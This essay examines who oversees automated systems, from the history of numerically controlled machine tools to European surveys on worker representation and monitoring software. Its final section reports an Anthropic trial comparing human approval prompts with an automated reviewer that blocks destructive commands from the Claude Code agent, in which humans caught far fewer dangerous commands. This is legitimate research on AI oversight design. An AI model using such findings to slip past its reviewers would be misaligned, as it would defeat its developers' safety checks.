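Their first plan would have required a control unit larger than Whirlwind, the laboratory's experimental digital computer. Jay Forrester, who ran Whirlwind, got round this by having the tape give only the length and duration of each straight segment of the path, while the control unit generated the small steps in between. Programmers still had to break every curve into segments and calculate where the centre of the cutter should go, which could take weeks for a complex part.

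Documents in MIT's archive record several reasons for the laboratory's choice, none of which concerns machinists. The laboratory's director, Gordon Brown, wrote to a colleague that the project was a chance to continue research from students' theses. Forrester needed new uses for Whirlwind, because the Navy had paid for it as part of a flight simulator and was losing patience with the cost. In a December 1949 memorandum, Forrester wrote that the original estimates of cost and time looked too optimistic "by a factor of five or ten" and proposed that the project's engineers, not its sponsors, set its objectives.

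Parsons objected that MIT had "complicated the problem" and asked to go back to the simpler machine. Instead, MIT replaced IBM's planned card reader with a tape reader of its own. It also gave up the milling machine that Parsons had hoped to manufacture, and installed one from Air Force stock at MIT. The project overspent by $80,000 before Parsons refused to put in more of the company's money. In December 1950 MIT applied for its own Air Force contract without telling Parsons, then took over the work. Brown had assured the Air Force that MIT had no commercial interest in the project, but by the time MIT took over, he was a director of a firm preparing to sell numerical controls.

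Much of Parsons's side comes from his recollections decades later, when he was still angry, but Forrester's memorandum and Brown's letters, written at the time, support the main points. MIT's approach also had technical advantages. Parsons accepted that a continuous path would give a smoother surface, and the Air Force was becoming more interested in large parts with complicated curves, which the original machine was less suited to making.

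| Design | How someone makes the instructions | Who needs the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Record-playback | A machinist cuts the first part while a recorder stores the movements | The machinist |
| Parsons's point-to-point machine | Engineers calculate a list of positions and depths | Engineers, with some filing skill on the shop floor |
| MIT's continuous-path machine | Programmers calculate the whole path of the cutter, usually with a large computer | Programmers and mathematicians |
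| Specialmatic | The operator assembles ready-made steps at the machine | The operator |

### Who paid for numerical control

In September 1952 MIT demonstrated its machine to representatives of 130 companies. Many doubted that such complicated electronics would work in a factory. The inventor Albert Thomas wrote to *Business Week* asking why the machine needed 250 electronic tubes and 175 relays when his own control used nine tubes.

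Two young economists at MIT then tried to show that numerical control would pay. They took parts the laboratory had already machined and asked workshops in New England to estimate the cost of making them by ordinary methods. The estimates varied widely, but the laboratory's costs were higher for the vast majority of jobs. George Newton, a senior member of the laboratory, replied that readers might conclude that numerical control was uneconomic, and he did not see how to write the report to avoid this. The final version acknowledged the high cost of programming and the weakness of the data, but still declared numerical control "now competitive with conventional manufacturing methods".

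The Air Force got around the problem by paying for the machines and for contractors to learn to use them. By the end of 1955 it had switched $100 million of machine orders from tracer control, in which the cutter follows a physical pattern, to numerical control. It placed more than 100 of the new machines in aircraft factories. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959.

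Some of this money went into APT, a programming language that could direct a machine along five axes. Several aircraft firms already had simpler languages that suited their work, but their senior managers imposed APT because they wanted Air Force contracts, which covered a firm's costs and added a profit. APT needed large computers and programmers trained in mathematics, and small firms that could not afford these lost access to some government work.

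This is the best-supported part of Noble's account. The Air Force created a market for a machine that private firms were reluctant to buy, and its requirements and MIT's ambitions explain much of the machine's form. This explanation doesn't depend on managers wanting more control over workers, and the firms' reluctance suggests that managers did not want that control enough to pay for it themselves. In 1950 a company called Arma demonstrated a much simpler numerically controlled lathe. According to press reports, the lathe took four minutes to make a part that took a skilled machinist thirty, and one less skilled operator could run up to four machines. Arma received hundreds of inquiries and no orders. It soon moved on to Navy work and never marketed the lathe seriously, but a manufacturer who badly wanted to depend less on machinists could at least have asked for one.

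The labour historian David Brody raised a related objection in a 1985 review of Noble's book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that Brody saw a gap in the book between the aims of the military and those of corporate industry, and thought its "dogmatism" harmed its thesis. Noble treats officers, engineers and managers as natural allies who distrusted human judgement for different reasons and reinforced one another. They may well have done so, but the Air Force wanted parts that needed five-axis machining, and would have wanted them whatever its officers thought of machinists.

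### What buyers said about record-playback

The failure of record-playback is better evidence about managers. GE demonstrated the system to machine-tool builders, aircraft firms and the Air Force, but sold only one, to the machine builder Giddings and Lewis for a large mill at Lockheed. Before regular production began, the buyers had switched to tapes prepared by computer.

Some of the complaints were about performance. If the machinist traced a pattern, the tape copied any error in the pattern, and the motors added more errors during recording and playback. Engineers could not yet play a recording back faster than it was made. Visitors thought the system, with its 200 or so tubes, was too complicated for a workshop, and some asked why a firm that already had a pattern would need a tape. GE also sold only to machine builders. Palmer thought small workshops would have wanted the system but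 never heard of it.

Other complaints were about who controlled the machine. An engineer from a leading machine-tool company told GE's staff that a machine should "do what I say, not what I do". This meant partly that record-playback could make only what a machinist could already make, and partly that the machine should follow management's instructions. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, told Noble that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Troup said numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

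Troup was thinking partly of output, since machinists who set a machine's speed could also limit how much it made. Another GE engineer, John Dutcher, recalled that Bethlehem Steel had asked for an automatic grinding machine because its operators would finish only a fixed number of steel rolls a day, perhaps eight. Managers who set the pace themselves could gain both power and output, so the request fits either explanation.

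The historian Merritt Roe Smith, whose review the obituary also summarises, thought Noble neglected economic explanations of innovation in favour of social and political ones. Noble had already answered this objection in the 1979 essay, arguing that if historians treat control as just another route to profit, they can no longer distinguish a machine that produces more per hour of work from one that raises output by weakening workers' resistance. This useful distinction resembles the one between joint surplus and profit, but it does not show that managers would have given up profit to keep control.

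Record-playback also had a technical limit, because no machinist can guide a cutter along five axes at once to make a recording. J. Francis Reintjes, who headed the MIT laboratory in the 1950s, stressed in a later engineering history that playback could not make some of the parts the Air Force needed. Noble had conceded this in 1979. Donald Hunt, who wrote MIT's in-house history of the project, said that even two axes were extremely difficult to coordinate by playback. Noble replied that numerical control had similar difficulties at first and received years of funding to overcome them, whereas GE moved Holmes to other work around 1950.

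Noble also argued that machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking jobs, so record-playback could have served ordinary workshops while the aircraft industry used numerical control. David Gossard, an engineer who later developed an updated version of the idea, estimated that 80% of work outside aerospace needed control of no more than two axes at once, with a simpler setting for the third. Technical performance therefore explains why the Air Force rejected playback for its most complex parts. It explains less well why ordinary workshops never got the chance to buy playback, although poor marketing and lack of money might be enough to explain that.

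### Cheaper methods that managers stopped

The first of the four tests is whether a deployer rejected a more productive design. The record-playback case cannot settle this, because nobody compared a finished version with numerical control in normal production. A small trial at Ford comes closer to settling it.

Ralph Kuhn supervised tool and die work at Ford's plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where programmers used a company computer language to make tapes. Kuhn thought this took too long and left expensive machines idle. In the late 1960s he spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simpler method, which used a calculator, a tape punch and five or six basic commands. The machinists and the programming office then each made tapes for the same three typical parts. The machinists' method cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time. For the next year and a half, the plant used it for all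 straight-cut milling. Then, as contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers insisted that workers should keep control of programming. Ford refused, and Kuhn's superiors ordered a return to the office method.

This is the most direct evidence in Noble's account for the control explanation. But it is one supervisor's story of a trial with three parts, and that supervisor had designed the winning method. Ford may also have had a financial reason for its decision. If the union gained a recognised right to the programming, it could later demand higher pay for it or resist further automation, so Ford might have accepted more expensive tapes for a while to avoid higher costs later. In terms of the earlier authority models, the two sides failed to find a bargain to share the savings.

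In a pilot programme at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, General Electric gave operators of numerically controlled machines more authority. The operators worked without foremen or a time clock, ran their own tool store and scheduled parts through the shop. They also received a bonus and some training in programming. Noble reports that morale improved, while staff turnover, absence and the scrap rate fell. After a few years the company ended the programme without the union's agreement.

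Managers said that the union wanted to extend the programme to other areas and plants, and that extending the bonus with it would cost too much. The union's business agent, who had been a shop steward in the programme, said that the company was losing control of the workforce. Both explanations could be true. Less scrap and absence would save money, so the managers' claim about cost depends on whether those savings would have exceeded the cost of the bonus across several plants. Either way, the operators clearly never had a secure right to make decisions, because managers could withdraw their authority even if they did the job well.

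Later machines at Lynn had built-in computers that let someone correct a program on the spot. GE allowed only supervisors and programmers to make corrections, and often locked the controls. If a program failed at night, when no programmer was there, the machine could stand idle until morning. Programmers said that operators lacked the training, though GE could presumably have trained them. Noble found that managers also feared losing control of the shop floor and upsetting their system of job grades and pay. Letting operators program might therefore have had a hidden cost, since they could then ask for a programmer's wage.

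### Small workshops and welding robots

A toolmaker provided a comparison for the second test, which asks whether designs differ where power differs and the technology is the same. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, president of Computer Tool and Die Systems in Michigan, challenged Noble's argument as the journalist James Fallows had described it in a review. Kuttner wrote that about 90% of tool and die companies had fewer than 50 employees, and more than half had fewer than ten. Kuttner had never seen such a workshop adopt numerical control successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge. The machinist in these workshops planned the cuts as well as making them, and so gained skill. Kuttner agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting.

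If Kuttner is right, numerical control did not by itself determine who would write the programs. That undermines any claim that the technology always deskills workers, which Fallows also found unpersuasive. It is compatible with Noble's broader view that people choose how to use a machine. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of power. A workshop with eight employees may be unable to afford a separate programmer, and it probably makes simpler parts than an aircraft company. An owner who wanted efficiency and had no interest in control could also have left programming to the machinist.

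Kuttner also cited a trade association's estimate that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small batches to order. Fallows answered with a 1983 survey by the magazine *American Machinist*, in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment and 60% of all machine tools. Numerically controlled equipment was therefore no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general.

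Small workshops were catching up as prices fell. This is consistent with Noble's argument that the cost and complexity of the Air Force's version had kept small firms out for years. The 1983 figures cannot show why aircraft firms and the Air Force chose that version in the 1950s, and a handful of American workshops cannot show what happened under other labour laws. Noble found, for example, that operators at a Norwegian weapons factory routinely edited their own programs.

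Industrial robots offer a version of the third test, which is whether the design changes when performance changes but power does not. George Devol based the first industrial robot on record-playback, in which a worker guided the robot's arm through a job such as welding or spray-painting and the arm then repeated the movements. Unimation built the first one in 1958 and sold it to General Motors three years later. Its founder, Joseph Engelberger, discussed numerical control with MIT's engineers in 1959 but found it too expensive and too difficult. An engineer can fairly easily describe a cutter's path along three axes, but a robot arm's surroundings are much harder to put into equations.

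According to Engelberger, managers often complained that workers who programmed robots would slow the work down. Firms bought the robots anyway. So employers who shared the machine-tool buyers' suspicions still accepted playback where numerical control performed badly enough. This suggests that a wish for control matters most when two designs perform about equally well. When computers improved, some robot makers moved towards numerical control, which fits the efficiency explanation. But Noble points out that the Air Force again encouraged the change, so performance was not the only thing that varied here either.

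### Private reasons and missing files

The fourth test compares private reasons with public ones, and the surviving evidence for it is uneven. Noble had good access to MIT's papers and Parsons's diary, but the Air Force had destroyed its files on the project before the research began. Noble acknowledges that this makes the Air Force's motives hard to reconstruct.

Records of one dispute inside the Air Force survive in some detail. Thomas Edwards, whom the Air Force had assigned to monitor the MIT project, argued in 1951 that recording a machine's movements would usually be cheaper than calculating them, because recording needed no high-speed computer. He thought digital instructions suited processes that needed 100 commands a minute or fewer, while MIT's milling machine needed 15,000. The Air Force stayed with MIT. Edwards's colleague Joseph Columbro later recalled that senior officers thought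 they had already invested too much in numerical control to try something different. If Columbro was right, the Air Force stayed because of money it had already spent, which fits neither of the two main explanations.

Noble's evidence about managers comes largely from interviews in the 1970s and early 1980s, some of them frank. Two managers at a Connecticut plant told him that operators could not write programs. Noble pointed out that operators already adjusted speeds and read the tapes to catch programmers' errors. The managers agreed, and one then admitted that they did not want operators to do the programming.

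In a document from the period, L. A. Leifer, an engineer at the machine builder Gisholt, listed the "unfavorable features" of Specialmatic. One was that operators determined speeds and the order of operations, so the system did not contribute to "close production control by management". Leifer thus openly counted management control as a product advantage, alongside the ordinary efficiency claim that numerical control saved setup time.

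This evidence shows that some managers and engineers wanted control, but not how much they would have given up for it. Those who described GE's demonstrations were recalling them three decades later, when they knew which design had won. Specialmatic, a rival to record-playback, also faced obstacles that had nothing to do with managers. Its makers had too little money to promote it, and Caruthers could not persuade the United Auto Workers to demand it.

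The labour conflict of the time may explain why GE wanted automation, but it cannot explain why buyers preferred numerical control to record-playback. Noble links GE's interest in automation to a bitter national strike in early 1946, after which the company set out to weaken its main union. GE's engineers developed record-playback in the aftermath of that strike and did not tell the union about it, so the conflict was equally present when GE built the design that depended on machinists.

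Numerical control still left machinists with a good deal of power. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so someone had to watch each cut and correct it. Operators could also turn a dial to slow the machine below its programmed speed. Noble often found these dials set at 70% or 80% throughout a workshop. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130% of the intended speed. Others locked the dials, then had trouble getting finished parts because operators could no longer make necessary corrections. Many firms that had put unskilled workers on the machines soon upgraded the job. Like the self-acting mule, the numerically controlled machine depended more on the cooperation of skilled workers than its promoters had expected.

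One history can show that such things happen but not how often. Noble wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement, to show that technology reflects social relations, and machine tools suited that purpose well. The industry had strong unions and several abandoned designs, and many of the inventors were still alive to explain them. It also had a customer that could pay for an expensive design for a decade, so such a design could survive there more easily than in most markets. Smith wrote in a review of the book that no comparable body of scholarship existed to measure it against, and *David F. Noble* adds that this was arguably still true in 2011.

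## Comparisons across workplaces and countries

Comparing workplaces can show whether the choice of machine determines the oversight design. Suppose two factories run the same machine, but one lets the operator rewrite its program and the other lets only an office programmer do so. The machine alone then can't explain who is allowed to rewrite the program. Power may explain the difference, but so may differences in the factories' size, products or worker training, any of which can make one design cheaper than another.

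Machine tools are good for such comparisons because builders replaced plain numerical control with computer numerical control (CNC) in the 1970s and 1980s. Cheap microprocessors let builders put a computer inside the machine, so a faulty program no longer had to go back to the programming office. On some models, someone at the machine could also type in a new program. British factories had about 9,700 CNC machines in 1976 and 25,800 in 1982.

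### Who proves the program

New programs nearly always contain errors. Someone therefore has to "prove" each one by cutting a first part, measuring it and correcting the program. Proving is the main act of oversight in this kind of work, because the person who does it checks the automated system and has the power to change what it does. In 1984 Wall and colleagues listed at least five ways of dividing the work, all of them possible on the same machine:

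| Writes the program | Proves it | Sets up the machine | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programmer | Setter | Setter | Loading and watching |
| Office programmer | Office programmer | Operator | Setting up, loading and watching |
| Setter | Setter | Setter | Loading and watching |
| Office programmer | Operator | Operator | Everything except writing programs |
| Operator | Operator | Operator | Everything |

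Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues (1982), in *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany*, conjectured that companies in each country would fit CNC into that country's existing traditions of engineering, organisation and labour. They rejected two common explanations of the effects of microelectronics, technical necessity and capitalism, which they thought tended to overlook national differences.

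Their full study, published a year later, covered six British and six West German companies, selected by plant size and by the number of identical parts made in a batch. In Britain, specialists usually did the programming, and companies often separated planning from programming. In West Germany, operators, foremen, planners and production engineers shared these tasks, and more programming happened on the shop floor. In both countries, larger plants and plants making larger batches used more specialists. But large West German plants still tended to involve the shop floor, while even small British companies with short production runs divided the work.

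This is good evidence that the machine did not determine the design. It is much weaker evidence about power, which Sorge and colleagues did not examine inside the companies. A West German employer might have left programming to operators because a works council pressed for it, or because its machinists already had the training and a separate programming office would have wasted money. Twelve companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The machines also differed slightly, because German builders of machine-tool controls took the American design as their model but followed a different course until the 1980s. The equipment may therefore explain some of the difference between the countries.

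In 1984, Clegg and colleagues avoided national differences by comparing two British companies that made small batches of complex aerospace parts. The smaller one had 150 employees and more than 40 CNC machines. Its operators proved programs and sometimes wrote them, while staff programmers worked alongside them and took the longer jobs. At the larger company, which had over 1,000 employees, operators minded the machines, separate workers set them up and a programming department did the rest. The researchers attributed the contrast to trust and informal management at the smaller company. They studied that company on and off for most of a year but visited the larger one only a few times. The companies also differed in size, not just in trust.

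### American plants

*New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) examines how workplaces that let blue-collar workers write programs differ from those that don't, a question that a survey can answer. Labour process theory suggests that few workplaces would allow this, since managers should want to keep planning away from the people who carry out the plan. Other writers expected the new machines to bring a general return of skill to the shop floor.

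Neither prediction fits the US plants studied in Kelley's (1989) *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*. The plants varied in size, and white-collar and blue-collar workers commonly shared control of the machines. A question that forces a manager to choose between the programmer and the operator would miss this shared control. Case studies from several countries also show no dominant trend towards lower or higher skill. Differences between the cases seem to depend on the type of machine, the system of industrial relations, and how many unexpected technical problems a company had.

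In the firms it visited, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one, although maintenance work had become more challenging. OTA also found some evidence, but not much, that firms could raise efficiency by using automation in ways that improved workers' jobs. Stronger evidence would have supported the control explanation, because it would have meant that firms that kept the duller jobs were passing up a more productive arrangement.

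Boustan (2022) found that US industries more exposed to CNC invested more and had higher labour productivity. Less-educated workers lost jobs in these industries, but total employment rose, and the gains were strongest in unionised jobs. These findings make it harder to argue that managers adopted CNC mainly to weaken unions. However, industry totals can't show whether union members who kept their jobs also kept the right to change programs.

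### What managers wanted and what they got

In 1983 Black, a senior manager at a British company with 2,500 employees, wrote an unusually candid account of its automation. The company's aims included improving quality, cutting costs, responding faster to the market and moving control of production from machinists to managers. Its 26 CNC machines did the work of 104 conventional ones. Each machinist ran two machines instead of one, for the same pay, so about 13 machinists could do what had taken 104, not counting the programmers. A new staff department took over the programming, and Black thought the operators had lost skill.

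This company passes the fourth test because its managers' own reasons for the purchase included control. But the purchase also brought a large gain in output, so we can't tell how much output they would have given up for control alone.

The owner of a much smaller British machining company told a researcher that he bought CNC machines mainly to stop depending on skilled workers, who could use their control over output and quality to bargain over wages. He planned for one production engineer to write and test every program, while operators set up and loaded the machines.

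The plan didn't work. The company's nine CNC machines used five different programming languages, and the engineer had no background as a machinist. Operators worked shifts and weekends when the engineer was away. In practice they tested most of the programs on the machines, and two of them regularly wrote programs as well. The owner then paid £10,000 for a computer that he hoped would take programming off the shop floor, but it worked with only four of the nine machines. When most of his workers joined a union, he made the shop steward redundant and sacked the next one.

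This owner had great power over his workers and openly wanted more, yet he still ended up with operators checking and rewriting programs. In a survey that recorded only who did the programming, he would have looked like an employer who trusted his machinists. Kuttner observed that small American workshops put experienced machinists in charge of numerical control, but this case suggests that some owners may have done so only after trying everything else.

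At another small British company, two operators at first knew more about programming than the office programmer and helped write and prove programs. As he gained experience, he needed them less. Then a miners' strike cut the company's orders, leaving the CNC machine with long runs of simple parts that already had proven programs. The operators grew bored and often failed to check the finished parts, and quality fell. They said that nobody paid them to check and that the machine should get the parts right anyway. This is roughly what Athey and colleagues' model predicts when workers lose authority and come to rely on the machine, although the operators also resented their pay and feared for their jobs.

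Burnes (1988), in *New technology and job design*, drew on a three-year study of nine engineering companies and rejected the view that technology determines jobs. He emphasised companies' existing structures and managers' values and competence. Competence is easily overlooked in arguments about power and efficiency. The owner who wanted to get rid of skilled workers had assumed that programs would be right first time, and a better-informed owner with the same motive might have designed the work differently.

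Production managers at engineering and metalworking firms in Quebec and Ontario gave technical reasons for adopting numerical control, which counts against labour process theory. But the managers were reporting their own reasons to an interviewer. Those reasons also concern only the decision to buy the machine, and a manager can buy a machine for its accuracy and later decide to lock its controls.

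### Designs made with skilled workers

A few projects in the 1980s involved workers before the design was fixed. In UTOPIA, which began in 1981, Nordic graphic workers' unions joined researchers from Sweden and Denmark to develop computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. Typographers tried mock-ups of the equipment before the software existed. In Manchester, the engineer Howard Rosenbrock led a project to build a "human-centred" lathe, which the operator would program at the machine.

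Neither design displaced the commercial alternatives. A union or a research council could support a prototype, but newspapers and machine shops bought their equipment from vendors, and managers placed the orders. The main technical idea behind the lathe still spread, as ordinary CNC controls increasingly let someone enter or edit a program at the machine, but the operator's right to use that feature did not. At Lynn, for example, General Electric locked the controls.

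Norwegian law required employers to work with the union when they introduced new technology. In Noble's account, all operators at a company there also trained as programmers, and programmers learned to work with operators so that they could adjust programs together. This case fits the second test better than most of the British evidence because the workers' legal rights plausibly explain why the company trained them. Still, a well-trained workforce might have made the same design worthwhile without the law.

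### Monitoring as a solution to a contracting problem

Economists who study trucking ask what a firm can write into a contract. A trucking company can't easily see how a driver treats an engine 500 miles away, so it can't pay directly for careful driving. One solution is for drivers to own their trucks, because they then pay for any damage. On-board computers are another. Simple ones record speed and stops for review after the trip. More advanced ones also report the truck's location during the trip, which helps a dispatcher find it another load.

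Thomas Hubbard, working partly with George Baker, used US data on individual trucks from the late 1980s and the 1990s to study the effects of on-board computers. As the computers spread, drivers became less likely to own their trucks, especially on long hauls. By improving the monitoring of drivers, the computers favoured companies that carried goods in their own fleets, but by improving coordination, they favoured outside carriers, who could combine loads from many customers.

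In this account, monitoring is valuable because it makes new contracts possible. A driver who no longer has to buy a truck avoids a large financial risk and might accept a tracker in return. Skott and Guy, who treat the same technology as power-biased, would point out that the driver also loses slack in the schedule. Data on who owns trucks can't settle this disagreement, because they don't show how hard drivers worked or whether their pay compensated them for the effort.

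Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2021) note in *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* that an employer may do best to reduce the variety of tasks in each job and group them by how easily it can monitor them. A retailer might therefore give one operator only quick refund approvals, which a dashboard can count, and send the disputes to someone else. To an outsider, this efficient response to a monitoring problem would look just like the separation of planning from execution that Braverman described.

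### Employee representation and monitoring software

The largest comparison concerns software that monitors workers. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 21,000 individual worksites in Europe, such as factories and shops, each with at least ten employees. About 27% of the sites used data analytics to monitor employee performance. About 25% had employee representation, meaning a trade union, works council or similar official body.

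Within the same country and industry, establishments with representation were 9.1 percentage points more likely to use such monitoring. Much of this gap exists because larger sites tend to have both. After Belloc and colleagues accounted for size, age, ownership, workforce, market conditions and who answered the survey, the gap fell to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Establishments with representation were also about 3 points more likely to have expanded their digital monitoring in the previous three years.

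Someone who thinks of monitoring as a thing managers impose on weak workers would expect the opposite. In a later version of the paper, Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) call the finding "unexpected". Their explanation starts from a model in which an employer sets a wage and decides whether to buy monitoring software, and the worker then decides how much effort to make. The worker's effort is:

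*e* = *a*μ(*w* − *w*₀)/δ

Here *w* is the wage and *w*₀ is what the worker would get after losing the job. The probability that the employer notices poor work is μ, *a* measures how much effort adds to the chance of success, and δ measures how unpleasant effort is. Monitoring affects profit through four channels, and representation changes each of them:

| Channel | Effect of monitoring | Effect of representation |
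|---|---|---|
| Implementation cost | The employer pays for the software and for reorganising work | Raises the cost, because the employer has to negotiate |
| Discipline | Poor work is easier to detect, so μ rises | Limits the use of data for sanctions, so μ rises less |
| Commitment | Workers resent being watched, so δ rises | Makes monitoring more acceptable, so δ rises less |
| Productivity | Better information helps managers organise work and training, so *a* rises | Restricts the use of data, so *a* rises less |

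Three of the four changes make monitoring less attractive to the employer. The model can therefore explain the survey result only if representation reduces workers' resentment enough to outweigh the other three.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Keep *a* at 1, and suppose that without monitoring μ is 0.5 and δ is 1. Each extra dollar of wages above the worker's fallback then buys 0.5 units of effort. If the employer imposes monitoring, μ rises to 0.8, but resentment doubles δ to 2, so the same dollar buys only 0.4 units. If a works council negotiates limits on the data, μ rises only to 0.7 and δ only to 1.2, so the dollar buys 0.58 units. An employer who cared only about profit might buy the software with the negotiated limits but not without them.

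This resembles the pay cut in the earlier authority example, where both sides gained from a bargain that scattered operators could not make. A works council can negotiate for them and complain if the employer breaks the agreement. The employer gives up some uses of the data and gets more cooperation in return.

The establishments' later innovation offers some evidence for such a bargain. Belloc and colleagues looked at incremental process innovation, where a site introduces a way of working that is new to it but not to its market. Their estimates, when combined, imply that at sites where over 40% of employees solved unfamiliar problems, monitoring was associated with a 9.9-percentage-point higher chance of this kind of innovation if employees had representation, but only 3.9 points if they did not. Workers with some protection may be more willing to let managers see their shortcuts. Belloc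 and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the pattern did not appear for new products or more radical process changes.

### The comparison at legal size thresholds

A well-organised company could be more likely to have both a works council and good software, so representation might not be the cause of the extra monitoring. To test this, Belloc and colleagues compared firms just above and just below the size at which the law gives workers a right to representation, such as 50 employees in France or 20 in Croatia. These firms should be similar in other ways, so if monitoring jumps at the threshold, the right to representation may be the cause.

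The study compared about 1,900 establishments within four employees of their country's threshold. Representation was 4.6 percentage points more common above the threshold, and digital monitoring was also more common. The two groups looked similar in age, profits and market conditions, and there was no clear sign that firms had stayed small to avoid the rules. Tests at false thresholds of 15, 20, 25 and 30 employees found no effect.

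The two 4.6-point figures are hard to reconcile. If the threshold changes monitoring only by creating representative bodies, nearly every site that gained a body because of the law must have taken up monitoring because of it. The difference in the full sample was only 3.6 points. Chance may have inflated the threshold result, the law may also strengthen bodies that already existed, or other rules may begin at the same size. Any of these would make the test less informative about the effect of representation.

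Belloc and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The survey measured size, representation and monitoring at the same time, so each could have influenced the others. Some countries apply the threshold to the whole firm, but the survey counted employees at one site. When the researchers kept only firms with a single site, the difference in monitoring was 3.8 points and no longer statistically significant. It was also not statistically significant when they compared only establishments within three employees of the threshold. In some countries, union rights depend on the number of union members instead of the number of employees, and the survey did not record union membership.

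The test also leaves out Germany and Austria, because the threshold there is five employees and the survey covered only workplaces with at least ten. Both are among the countries where works councils must approve monitoring technology, so the threshold result provides little evidence about the strongest form of shared power. However, the overall association looked similar when the researchers restricted the sample to countries that give representatives special rights over monitoring.

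### Does conflict explain the link?

A supporter of the control explanation could answer that managers monitor more where workers are organised because the managers have more power to win back. But the same supporter might have predicted less monitoring there, because organised workers can block it. The survey can't test the explanation if either result would confirm it.

Belloc and colleagues tested whether managers were responding to conflict. If they were, the link between representation and monitoring should weaken after accounting for strikes and other industrial action in the previous three years and for managers' reports of a bad atmosphere at work. The link remained positive and significant, which rules out the simple explanation that strikes lead to surveillance. The test is less convincing against the possibility that managers are responding to a union's power, because a union strong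 enough to win without striking would look peaceful in these data, and its employer might still want more control.

Presidente compared industries across countries and found more robots where there had been more strikes. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) explain his reasoning in *Robots and Worker Voice*. When a firm buys a specialised machine, workers can refuse to run it unless they get a raise. This hold-up problem would normally discourage firms with strong unions from investing. But a robot that needs few workers reduces the threat, so a strong union may give the firm a reason to buy one. As Presidente's argument predicts, the effect was larger in industries where firms had spent heavily on equipment they could not easily resell.

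Applied to oversight, the argument predicts that firms may replace operators who have a lot of power over a system. If a retailer's operators could stop all refunds by refusing to approve them, the retailer would have a reason to prefer an automated reviewer, even one that made slightly more mistakes. Aggregate data on industrial robots can only suggest this, and those robots replaced manual work rather than oversight.

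Belloc, Burdin and Landini also found more robots in establishments with employee representation, but past strikes did not explain the difference. The two results may be compatible, because a strike at one factory could persuade managers at others in the same industry to automate, and a comparison between individual establishments would not show this effect. The link between representation and robots disappeared after the researchers accounted for representatives' influence over training, working time and the organisation of work. The researchers think representatives made automation easier by helping to retrain workers and redesign jobs.

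In a follow-up, *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) studied Italian firms around the threshold of 15 employees, above which workers can ask for a representative body. Representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools, such as big-data analytics, by 6 percentage points but had no significant effect on purchases of robots. Training and process innovation increased, with no sign of changes in hiring or in the mix of workers. The results varied with the method and the type of technology, so the 6-point figure is uncertain. Still, the pattern doesn't suggest that firms were trying to replace troublesome workers, since firms with that aim would be expected to buy robots first.

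German evidence points partly the other way. Genz and colleagues (2019) found that plants with works councils used fewer digital technologies than plants without them, but used more where many employees did physically demanding work. A council can delay a new system by insisting on consultation, and it has more reason to help if the system spares its members heavy lifting. This suggests that the effect of shared power depends on what workers expect from the technology. Refund operators might welcome an agent that handled abusive customers and resist one that timed their approvals.

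### What a "yes" can hide

All these surveys are better at recording whether a workplace uses a technology than how it uses it. Two retailers that have made nearly opposite choices about managers' power could both report in Belloc and colleagues' survey that they use data analytics to monitor performance. One might have agreed with its works council that managers will see only weekly totals for each team and will never use them to dismiss anyone, while the other ranks every operator by the minute and fires the slowest.

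The model's assumption is that representatives limit what managers do with the data, and that workers accept monitoring because of these limits. The survey doesn't record any limits, so its results would look the same whether representatives had negotiated strict rules or approved whatever management proposed. Telling these cases apart would require survey questions about who sees the data, what managers may do with it and whether anyone can switch the system off.

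Surveys of workers give slightly more direct evidence about job design. Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2021) drew on two surveys, from 2010 and 2015, each covering nearly 44,000 workers in 35 European countries. They used workers' descriptions of their tasks to estimate how easily a machine could take over each job. Jobs in workplaces with employee representation were harder to automate, and the difference was largest among less-educated workers.

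Belloc and colleagues explain this with a model in which job design and worker representation affect each other. Without representation, an employer gains from simplifying jobs, because simple work is easier to monitor and the workers are easier to replace. Workers in such jobs have little to gain from organising, so they don't. Where workers do have representation, the employer may do better with varied jobs that people care about doing well, and those workers have more reason to maintain their representative body. Under some conditions both sides would be better off with the second pattern, but the first can persist because neither side gains by changing alone. Belloc and colleagues do not claim that they can tell from their data whether job design or representation came first.

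A retailer could get stuck in the same way. Operators who only click "approve" have little reason to organize a union, and as long as they have no union, the retailer has little reason to let them do more than approve.

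## Controlled experiments on human approval and the wish for control

In an experiment, researchers can measure how much the person who clicks "approve" contributes by slipping a dangerous action in among ordinary ones and seeing who stops it. Surveys can't show this, though they can count the workplaces that use a technology. Other experiments, mostly by economists, measure what people will give up to keep a decision for themselves. The control explanation relies on this wish to keep decisions.

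### A trial of approval prompts

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked the developer to approve commands and file changes, an operator-in-the-loop design. In its newer "auto mode", an automated reviewer checks proposed commands and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's own systems. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) compares the two approaches.

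Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

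The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. A human check is most valuable where it catches what the software misses, but the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through. Using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

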